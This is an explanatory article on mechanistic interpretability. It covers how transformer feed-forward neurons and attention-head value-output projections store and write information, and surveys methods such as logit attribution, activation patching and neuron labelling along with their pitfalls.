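# Locating knowledge and behaviour in the feed-forward layers and value-output projections of transformers

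## What feed-forward layers and value-output projections compute

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, and outputs a score for every token that might come next. In each block, attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, and then a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), transforms the vector at each position separately. Training adjusts the numbers inside these parts, called parameters or weights, so whatever the model has learned about French cities or English plurals must be stored in them.

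Mechanistic interpretability is the study of where and how a transformer's computations produce its behaviour. An attention map is the easiest thing to look at. It is a grid showing how strongly each position draws on each earlier one, but it doesn't show what information an attention head moves between positions, and it leaves out the feed-forward layers (MLPs) altogether. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) wrote that MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and called their own lack of progress on those layers a major weakness of the work.

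### The block as a series of additions

Most later research uses the description of the transformer in that 2021 paper. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Write r for the stream at one position. In current models each part of a block first normalises its input, meaning that it rescales the vector to a standard size, and the block then makes two additions:

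r′ = r + Attention(Norm(r))

r″ = r′ + MLP(Norm(r′))

The MLP term at a position depends only on the stream at that position, while the attention term also depends on the streams at earlier positions. Layers only add to the stream, so each layer's output remains available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

### The MLP as a sum over neurons

Inside the MLP, a first matrix expands the normalised stream vector x into a much wider list of numbers, a nonlinear function φ acts on each number separately, and a second matrix (the down-projection) brings the result back to the width of the stream. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model on which much of this research began, has a stream of 768 numbers and 3,072 hidden units in each of its 12 layers. Each hidden unit is a neuron. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings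 of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out, the whole layer is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = Σₙ aₙ vₙ, where aₙ = φ(x · wₙ)

The input weights wₙ determine when neuron n fires, and the activation aₙ is a number measuring how strongly it fires on a given input. The output vector vₙ is fixed by training, and the neuron adds aₙvₙ to the residual stream. This structure can be compared to a memory of keys and values. The MLP activations, the wide list of all the aₙ before the down-projection, are easy to confuse with the MLP output, the single vector produced by summing the neurons' contributions.

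Most open models of recent years use a gated version, usually one called SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) describes as a common design in families such as LLaMA and Qwen. A gated neuron has a third set of weights, the gate gₙ, and multiplies two readings of the stream:

aₙ = Swish(x · gₙ) × (x · wₙ), where Swish(z) = z × σ(z)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so Swish(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. The layer is still the sum of aₙ vₙ. A ReLU neuron, whose φ sets negative numbers to zero, can only add its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can also subtract it, because when the gate is strongly open, the activation has the same sign as x · wₙ.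 They also note that flipping the signs of both wₙ and vₙ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. So the output vector of a gated neuron alone determines a line through the stream, but not which way the neuron pushes along it.

### The head as a weighted copy through a fixed matrix

An attention head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output, and they fall into two pairs that do separate jobs. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit. For a destination position i it compares the stream there with the stream at every position j up to i and produces attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which are never negative and add up to one. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit. Their product is a single matrix W_OV, and the head adds to position i

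head(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W_OV)

where xⱼ is the normalised stream at source position j. In words: transform every source vector by the same matrix, then take the weighted average. The value matrix first squeezes the stream into a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so one head can carry only a thin slice of what is at the source.

A head's only nonlinearity is in choosing where to attend, so when its attention weights are held fixed, its output is a linear function of the source vectors. Doubling every source vector doubles the output, and if each source vector is a sum of two parts, the output is the sum of what the two parts would have produced separately. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which we run a model once, record its attention patterns, and then run it again with those patterns imposed. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore normalisation,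 the final scores in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

In the one-layer models of that study, some heads raised the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at". Because of the split, the OV circuit has no access to the destination token, so a head attending to "keep" writes the same output in both cases. The same head therefore also raised the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Unlike the OV circuit, an MLP layer cannot be represented by a single matrix, because a nonlinear function sits between its two matrices.

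### From vectors to token scores

After the last block, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by the unembedding, a matrix with one vector per vocabulary token. The dot product of the stream with a token's vector is that token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of every head and neuron, each logit is also a sum of contributions from these components. Direct logit attribution measures a component's contribution to the logit of "Paris", for example, as the dot product of the vector it added at the final position with the unembedding vector of "Paris".

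The method grew out of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes the step from one to the other. Each head's contribution can be split further because it is a sum over source positions. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this to measure how much each stretch of a prompt adds to the next token's score through each head.

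Suppose a neuron has activation 3 at the final position of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the dot product of its output vector with the unembedding vector of "Paris" is 0.4, and with that of "Rome" 0.1. The neuron then adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the logit of "Paris" and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 to that of "Rome", raising the difference between them by 0.9. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, this multiplies the odds of "Paris" against "Rome" by e^0.9, or about 2.5. A gated neuron with the same output vector and activation −3 would lower both logits and divide the odds by the same factor.

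*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) named the two factors in this product. The 0.4 is a static score, which anyone can compute from the weights for every token in the vocabulary without running the model. The 3 is a dynamic coefficient, which depends on the prompt and so can't be computed from the weights alone.

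The arithmetic leaves out the normalisation that most models apply just before the unembedding, which divides the final stream by a scale that depends on all components together. Researchers usually treat that scale as a constant for a given run. Direct logit attribution also leaves out a component's effects through later layers. If a neuron writes a vector that a head ten layers later uses to promote "Paris", the neuron can still score near zero.

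### Replacing activations to see what changes

To detect indirect effects, researchers overwrite one internal value while the model runs and let the rest of the computation continue from there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers all such interventions with one formula, which measures how much an output of interest F changes when researchers replace a component's activation with another value.

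Ablation replaces a component's activation with an uninformative value to test what the model can no longer do without it. The replacement can be zero, the component's average activation over a dataset, or its activation on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the average as slightly more principled than zero, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and may be a value that the rest of the model never receives in practice.

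Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a second, deliberately chosen prompt. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", one first runs it on "The Louvre is in" and saves, for example, the output of every MLP. One then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites a single MLP output with its saved counterpart, and measures the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". If the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the overwritten output carried information about which landmark the prompt names. One then repeats the test at the next layer or position.

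The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts above are English sentences about the location of a landmark, so components that represent the language or the type of question have similar activations in both runs, and patching them has little effect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model represents the language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" would show where it determines which attribute to recall. Ablation can't isolate one kind of information in this way, because removing an activation removes everything it carried.

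Patching can go in two directions. Noising copies a value from a corrupted run (one on a prompt that does not call for the behaviour) into a clean run to see whether the behaviour is damaged. Denoising copies a clean value into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour recovers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric.

### Why neurons are a natural unit, and why they often disappoint

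All of these methods need a unit to measure or replace. For the MLP the obvious unit is the neuron, and the nonlinearity gives a mathematical reason for that choice. In a network without one, x W₁ W₂, rotating the intermediate vector by any rotation matrix O and undoing the rotation in the next layer leaves the output unchanged, since x W₁ O O⁻¹ W₂ = x W₁ W₂. The individual coordinates of the intermediate vector are therefore no more meaningful than coordinates along any other rotated set of axes.

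An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom because its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). When the architecture singles out a space's coordinate axes in this way, the space has a privileged basis, which creates some incentive during training to align meaningful quantities with those axes.

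MLP activations have a privileged basis because φ acts on each of them separately. The individual coordinates of an MLP output are arbitrary, because the down-projection mixes the neurons and adds the result to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Once the per-coordinate scaling factors of the normalisation are folded into the neighbouring weights, one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour.

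In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP activations rather than coordinates of MLP outputs. They hypothesise that the gap arises because the activations have a privileged basis. Earlier comparisons often used the outputs, which made neurons look worse as units of analysis than they are.

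A privileged basis makes it more likely that meaningful quantities will line up with individual neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is roughly a property of the input that the network represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, but this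 rarely does harm if the features rarely occur together.

The width needed to represent features in superposition depends on how later layers read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, gives two bounds from idealised models. A single linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of features that are nonzero at once, while a more elaborate decoder that exploits their sparsity can work with a width linear in that number.

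*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemanticity from the related idea of superposition. Polysemanticity is a property observed in neurons, while superposition is a hypothesis about how the network arranges its features. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. A fact can be hard to locate because it may be spread over many neurons, each of which probably has other functions too.

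### Four meanings of "the model does it here"

Someone who reports that a model recalls where the Colosseum is "in layer 17" may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest evidence that a component contributes to a task is that it is active while the model performs the task. Checking this takes one run and no intervention. But a strongly active neuron may be responding to something else in the prompt, or a later layer may cancel what it writes. Zhang and colleagues therefore use activation size as a first screen for candidates.

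Ablation and noising test whether a component is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. Denoising tests whether it is sufficient, meaning that restoring it, or keeping it while removing its competitors, produces the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two imaginary circuits. In the first, the answer requires both components A and B. Corrupting A alone ruins the answer, so A is necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does nothing because B is still corrupted. In the second, either A or B is enough, so corrupting A alone does nothing, while restoring it in a corrupted run recovers the answer. An experimenter who ran only one of the two tests would miss A in one of these circuits.

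Recent studies tend to test for both necessity and sufficiency. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) measures how much ablating a group of neurons changes the next-token distribution, and reports a group of six that is necessary and sufficient for putting "an" before a vowel. It also requires that the layers in question matter for the prompt. This is sensible because any group of neurons in a layer that contributes nothing would pass a sufficiency test.

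A useful answer must be small as well as necessary and sufficient, because the full model is necessary and sufficient for everything it does, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) observes. It should arguably be specific too. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) searches for heads and neurons whose removal harms performance on one fact in one task, but not on other facts or on the same fact in other tasks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) set a stricter requirement in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split the weights into many small pieces and require that the pieces deemed unimportant on an input can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage, without spoiling the output.

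The strongest claim about a component is that its own parameters encode the fact or skill. Tests on activations do not establish this, because an activation depends on everything upstream. For example, an MLP in an early layer might write "Rome" into the residual stream at the word "Colosseum", and a head in a later layer might copy it to the end of the sentence. Ablating the head destroys the answer and patching in its clean output restores it, but the head's weights may contain nothing about Rome and only copy whatever city is there. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to activation-based localisation in general, since a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals that other components produced. The paper instead transplants weights from a specialised model into its base model while keeping the input the same. A component with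 a strong causal effect may also be only a small part of the mechanism, a caution that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies to localisation as a whole.

Attention maps cannot establish activity, storage, necessity or sufficiency. They are unreliable even for activity because attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing to do on a given text still has to attend somewhere, often to a default token whose value vector is close to zero. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less (0.09) than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 (0.5), but the map shows only the weights. Weighting the map by the length of the value vectors, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021, fixes this but does not show what the vectors contain. Necessity and sufficiency are claims about what would happen if something were changed, and a map records a single run without changes.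 Maps also cannot show what a head stores, because setting its W_OV to zero stops it from writing anything but leaves its own attention map on the same text unchanged.

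## Reading feed-forward neurons from their weights and the text that triggers them

Researchers can learn a good deal about a neuron without changing the model. They can run the model over a large corpus and collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and they can project its output vector through the unembedding to see which tokens it promotes. Both methods take little enough compute to apply to thousands of neurons. They can show when a neuron is active and suggest what its weights store, but they cannot show whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

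### Keys that match patterns and values that favour tokens

A key-value memory compares an input with a list of keys and returns a sum of values, weighted by how well each key matches. An MLP has nearly the same form. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) derives a testable claim from this resemblance. Each neuron's input weights (its key) should match some pattern in the text, and its output vector (its value) should favour the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

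In "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories", Geva et al. used a 16-layer model trained on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text and randomly picked 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. For each neuron, they computed the activation after every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that appeared in at least three of the 25 prefixes.

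Annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron they examined, 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the prefixes. In layers 1–9 most patterns were shallow, meaning that the prefixes shared words. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fired on prefixes ending in "substitutes". In layers 10–16 more of the patterns were semantic. One neuron in layer 16 fired on text about television shows that had no wording in common. In a test without annotators, deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activations less in upper layers, which is consistent with this shift.

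The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers compared the top token of each output vector with the token that actually followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never agreed in layers 1–10. From layer 11 the agreement rate rose, but it reached only 3.5%, compared with the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. Of the 100 vectors with the most confident predictions, 97 were in layers 11–16. For 46 of the 100, the top token matched the continuation of at least one of the neuron's top 50 triggers. This test is lenient because a single match is enough. The neuron for "part" matched 92% of its triggers ("in large part"), while the one for "jail" matched only 4%.

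A single neuron usually does not determine the layer's output either. If the layer is a memory, its output is the sum of hundreds of partial matches. A typical prefix activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token differed from the top token of every individual neuron. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

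### Output vectors as concepts in the vocabulary

In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues tested whether an output vector's top tokens have something in common. This is a looser test than matching the exact next token, which may be too strict. Annotators looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens of each sampled vector and marked any theme shared by at least four. In GPT-2 they could assign 37% of the tokens to a theme, against 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In the Wikipedia model the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. One GPT-2 vector favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Unlike the next-token agreement, these themes appeared in every layer.

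The whole layer's output was harder to interpret than its parts. In GPT-2, annotators could assign only 11.8% of the top tokens to a theme, excluding themes made up of function words and punctuation. In the random baseline, where there were no themes to find, people still found them for about one token in six.

The same paper argued that MLPs build predictions mainly by promoting tokens, that is, by raising their scores. In a 24-layer GPT-2, when a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place and it stayed there, the strongest of the layer's ten largest contributions raised that token's score by 8.5 on average, and the mean contribution was 1.3. When a layer displaced the top-ranked token, the mean contribution to that token was close to zero (0.1), and the token lost first place mostly because others overtook it.

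In one intervention experiment, researchers chose ten output vectors whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while GPT-2 continued a set of provocative prompts. Toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The projection can therefore predict the effect of raising a neuron's activation, but this doesn't show that the model uses the neuron that way without intervention.

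### Neurons that recur across models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for meaningful neurons by testing which ones a second model also learned. They compared GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points, correlating the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens. For a baseline, they randomly rotated the other model's activations, which destroys the privileged basis. They called a neuron universal if the correlation with its best match exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

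These few neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Many fired on one particular word, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neuron. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature or a topic. They were silent most of the time and occasionally fired strongly, as one would expect of a detector for a single thing. The inputs to the other neurons roughly followed a bell curve. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a later study, reports that zeroing universal neurons shifts the model's predictions, while zeroing all the others barely does. This result is surprising, since the others make up more than nine tenths of the layer at the 2024 threshold, and it would be worth replicating.

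Gurnee and colleagues amended the promotion account after examining the output vectors of universal neurons. Past the middle of the network, neurons that make a coherent set of tokens more likely become increasingly common, but in the final layers neurons that make such a set less likely are more common. These suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token actually belongs to the set they suppress. Labelling a year-suppressing neuron correctly therefore requires both its triggers, which alone would suggest a year detector, and its output vector, which shows that it makes years less likely.

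They also found a neuron in the last layer whose effect does not show up at all in the vocabulary projection. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron. Fixing its activation at high values increased the scale of the final normalisation, which shrank all the model's logits and made its predictions less certain. Direct logit attribution misses this effect because it treats that scale as a constant.

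### The angle between what a neuron reads and what it writes

A simple way to study a neuron's input and output vectors together is to compute their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine about 0.03 above or below zero, so large values are unlikely to be due to chance. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that nearly all GPT-2 neurons with very high firing rates had opposite input and output vectors, which they listed among their unexplained results.

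Gerstner and Schütze extended the comparison to gated neurons, which have three vectors and therefore three cosines: input with output, gate with output, and gate with input. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5, a cut-off they describe as permissive. The first two cosines sort neurons into six classes. The sign of the gate-output cosine doesn't matter, because flipping the input and output vectors together changes that sign without changing the neuron's behaviour.

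| Input-output cosine | Gate aligned with output | Gate not aligned with output |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Below −0.5 | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Between | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose the residual stream already contains a direction that predicts "review". An enrichment neuron detects that direction and adds more of it, and a depletion neuron detects it and subtracts some. A conditional enrichment neuron adds more only if its gate also detects something else, such as a sign that a verb should come next. A proportional change neuron detects "review" with its gate, then adds or subtracts "review" by an amount that depends on the other direction it reads. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unrelated to either of the two it reads.

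Across 12 models, conditional enrichment dominated the early-middle layers, and the last few layers tended towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons (up to half in layers 7–11) wrote along a direction that they also read, and more than 80% of that quarter were conditional enrichment neurons. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add information related to whatever the text mentions, such as Dublin when the residual stream contains Ireland, but they had not yet tested this by ablation.

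The third cosine, between gate and input, was close to zero for most neurons. Even so, the two vectors often detected the same concept in the neurons they examined by hand. This is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine of about 0.7 with (1, 1). Requiring a match with both vectors makes the detector more selective. A cosine near zero is therefore poor evidence that two weight vectors are about different things.

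The sign of the gate complicates reading a neuron's effect from its weights. When the gate reading is slightly negative, the Swish function returns a small negative number, so a conditional enrichment neuron subtracts what it would otherwise have added. One neuron classed from its weights as depleting "again" in fact reinforced it where "again" was a plausible next word.

### Reader-writer coupling

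The most thorough treatment of the relation is from October 2026. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, call the two halves of a neuron its reader and its writer. The writer is the output vector v. In place of the raw input weights they use an effective reader ū, the direction in which a small change to the residual stream would most increase the neuron's activation, averaged over a sample of text. This takes the activation function and the normalisation into account. The pairing coordinate of a neuron is

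m = ū · v = |ū| |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two. If m is −0.5, an extra 0.1 of activation adds a vector to the stream that would lower the same neuron's activation by about 0.05 if the neuron could read the stream again. It can't, since each layer runs once per token, but neurons in later layers do read the result.

To find out whether training produces the pairing, they shuffled it. Their re-pairing test keeps all the readers and all the writers of a layer and reassigns writers to readers at random. Any statistic of the readers alone, or of the writers alone, stays exactly the same, so whatever changes must depend on which writer belongs to which reader. The statistic they compared describes the layer's Jacobian J, the matrix of how its output responds to small changes in its input:

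C = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²

C is 1 if J equals its transpose and −1 if J equals minus its transpose. For a layer with one neuron, C is cos² θ. The researchers trained models of 29, 124 and 405 million parameters, each from three random seeds. In every trained model, C was higher than in all 999 random re-pairings, while in untrained models C fell within the range of the re-pairings. In the middle layers of the largest models, only about a third of the effect came from individual neurons' own input and output weights, and the rest came from pairs of neurons in which each reads what the other writes.

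In the 405M-parameter models, 83.2% of neurons had a negative m, meaning that they write against their own reader, compared with half before training. Among the 16 neurons per layer with the largest absolute m, the share was 98.5%. The 83.2% figure comes from only eight text positions, so the measured sign of weakly coupled neurons is close to random. With 4,096 positions, the share across all neurons was about 95%.

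The opposition appeared within the first few percent of training. It did not form when Oh and colleagues shuffled the training tokens, but it reached full strength when they kept the order intact within chunks of 32 tokens. When they permuted the writers partway through training and resumed, each writer changed to fit its new reader, while the readers hardly changed. The writers adapted only partly, yet the model's loss recovered completely after all but the latest of these permutations. So a different pairing predicts text equally well, and Oh and colleagues leave open the question of what the opposition is for.

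In one 405M model, 167 of the 381 opposed neurons with the strongest coupling raised the logit of the correct next token on average, so opposition does not imply suppression of the right answer.

These results fit poorly with the enrichment neurons of Gerstner and Schütze, partly because most of the small models here had no gate. Both studies measured OLMo-1B, which is gated. In its first layer, all but one neuron in 200 appear to reinforce what they read when judged by raw weights, but the same proportion appear to oppose it when judged by the effective reader. The sign reverses because the gates in that layer are negative most of the time. Classifying neurons from weights alone is therefore risky in the early layers of gated models, although Oh and colleagues found that it agreed with the effective reading on 96–99% of neurons in their small and medium ungated models.

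### What this does to the vocabulary reading

Oh and colleagues also examined all 294,912 neurons in their three 405M models. For each neuron, they measured how much its contribution directly changed the next-token logits when it fired most strongly, and how neurons in later layers responded. They counted a direct change in the logits as material if it was at least a quarter of the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens.

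About seven in ten neurons had little direct effect on the logits and acted through later layers. One in twelve moved the logits materially, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the network. Most of the others moved the logits weakly or handled special material such as numbers and dates. The exact figures depend on the cut-off for a material effect. Across all groups, 10.6% of neurons passed the cut-off of 0.25, but 16.8% would have passed at 0.20 and 7.0% at 0.30. Even neurons that moved the logits materially at their strongest activations almost never did so at their median activation.

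This plausibly explains why Geva and colleagues found almost no agreement between triggers and top tokens in the lower layers, where neurons mainly affect other neurons. It also weakens the case for the common practice of treating a neuron's top tokens as its function. The themes that annotators found in every layer of GPT-2 did exceed a random-vector baseline, but an output vector can point towards "coffee" and "tea" without the neuron ever making the model more likely to produce either. The projection is still a reasonable first guess at a neuron's function in the last few layers, but in earlier layers one needs to know which later neurons respond to the vector.

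The list of tokens can also fail to show what a neuron responds to. One neuron in block 19 of a 405M model fired on "algae", "bacteria" and "hemoglobin", but the top tokens of its output vector were "them", "the" and "a".

### Labels that fit the top examples

A label based on a neuron's strongest triggers leaves out nearly everything else the neuron does. For each neuron in the Wikipedia model, annotators saw only the 25 prefixes that triggered it most strongly. At least a tenth of a layer's neurons were active on a typical prefix, so an average neuron was active on roughly ten million prefixes or more.

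Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that the sentences that most activate a neuron can be badly misleading about what it represents. They studied BERT, a 2018 language model that encodes whole sentences. On questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated "neuron 221" asked about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia passages they were historical events introduced by a date, and on novels they described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Each set seemed to show a single concept. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction will resemble each other. The pattern changes between corpora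 because each corpus covers a different region.

Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, which has no privileged basis, so it isn't surprising that random directions did just as well. The universal neurons suggest that MLP neurons are more likely to differ from random directions. The warning about using one corpus still applies to MLP neurons, though less to the study of the Wikipedia model, which was trained only on Wikipedia text.

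In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe some 300,000 neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. The neurons fired on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of the phrases on which the neurons fired. Among these top descriptions, those with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate.

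The scoring method explains much of this. It used ten text samples per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the score reflects the error only if "2001" appears in one of the random samples, which is very unlikely.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as described. For a neuron labelled "years", one can give the model "The year after 2023 is", patch in the neuron's activation from a prompt with a different year, and see whether the answer changes to match. They found no evidence of such an effect for the neurons they tested. The description of a neuron may be wrong, or it may be right but several other neurons may serve the same function. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among universal neurons, so the second explanation can't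 be dismissed.

Researchers have since become more careful about the evidence they use to label neurons. For the 2026 census, a language model read 42 passages per neuron, ranging from its strongest firing to its thousandth strongest, plus 28 from ordinary and negative activations. It also saw measurements of the neuron's effects on later layers and on the logits. A second model sorted the resulting records into 24 classes. A third independently classified a sample of 3,000 neurons and agreed with the second on 76% of them, or 92% when the classes were grouped into four broad families. This agreement is a check on consistency, but none of the models had to predict how a neuron would behave on new text, the test that the GPT-4 descriptions failed.

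Neuron labels have a poor record, but that alone is not a reason to prefer other units. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an MLP's own keys and values come close in interpretability to sparse autoencoders, networks trained to extract more interpretable features from a model's activations.

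## Reading what attention heads write through their value-output projections

A neuron always writes along one direction, its output vector, but a head can write many different vectors because its value-output (OV) matrix transforms whatever the residual stream contains at the positions it attends to. Describing a head's contribution therefore requires measuring both how much it attends to each position and what the OV matrix produces from the residual stream there.

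### Attention weight and the length of what is written

Attention weight alone is a poor measure of how much a token contributes to a head's output. In the earlier example, two tokens have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and OV outputs of lengths 0.1 and 5, so their contributions have lengths 0.09 and 0.5. The token that gets a tenth of the attention accounts for about 85% of the summed length.

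Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed that such mismatches between attention weight and contribution are systematic in BERT. They ran 992 Wikipedia extracts through the model and measured the length of each weighted OV output. The start token, the separator token and punctuation received very large attention weights but contributed little. For the separator, the rank correlation between a head's attention weight and the length of the OV output before weighting was −0.69, so heads tended to give it more attention when its OV output was small. The correlation was −0.34 for the start token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and close to zero for all other tokens.

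Earlier researchers had noticed that changing attention to the separator barely affected BERT's predictions. They suggested that heads attend to it when no other token provides useful information. This can work because the separator's outputs are short, so attending to it adds little. Common words also had shorter outputs than rare ones, although they did not receive less attention. In a German-to-English translation model, output lengths matched source words to their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

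A vector's length still doesn't show its direction. Two long vectors pointing in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may have no effect on the answer if no later component responds to it.

In models that generate text from left to right, the heavily attended token is usually the first one, which researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured the sink in the smallest GPT-2. In texts of 40 tokens, positions in the second half gave the first token 56% of their attention on average in layers 4–11. The first MLP turns the first token's position vector into one with a few huge coordinates. The sink depended on this step, on key weights that pick up those coordinates, and on a constant term in the queries. Removing the constant term reduced the average to 25%, and giving the first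 token the position vector of the second reduced it to 1.7%. Erasing the first token's identity changed almost nothing. Other architectures lack one or more of these components and still have sinks, so there is probably no universal mechanism. The experiments explain why heads attend to the first token, but they did not measure what the heads write from it.

Heads that matter for a task seem less affected by the sink. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained vectors that make Llama 3.1 8B perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to the residual stream halfway through the model. Randomly chosen heads in later layers attended mostly to the first token, while the heads with the most influence on the answer attended more to the last few positions. Zeroing these influential heads hurt accuracy far more than zeroing the same number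 of random ones.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the vectors work through OV matrices. They multiplied a vector by the OV matrix of every later head, added up the results, rescaled the sum to the vector's original length and injected it in place of the vector. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, while a similar reconstruction from MLPs restored much less. The sum uses no attention weights, so the OV matrices alone are enough to predict much of the effect.

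### Only the product of the two matrices is determined

The model's behaviour determines the OV matrix but not its two factors, the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O. For any invertible matrix R,

W_V W_O = (W_V R)(R⁻¹ W_O)

Doubling W_V and halving W_O doubles the length of every value vector but leaves the head's output unchanged on every input, because taking a weighted average over positions is a linear operation. The length of a value vector is therefore arbitrary until the output matrix has acted on it. Kobayashi and colleagues measured lengths after the output matrix, which makes their method safer than weighting an attention map by the length of the value vectors.

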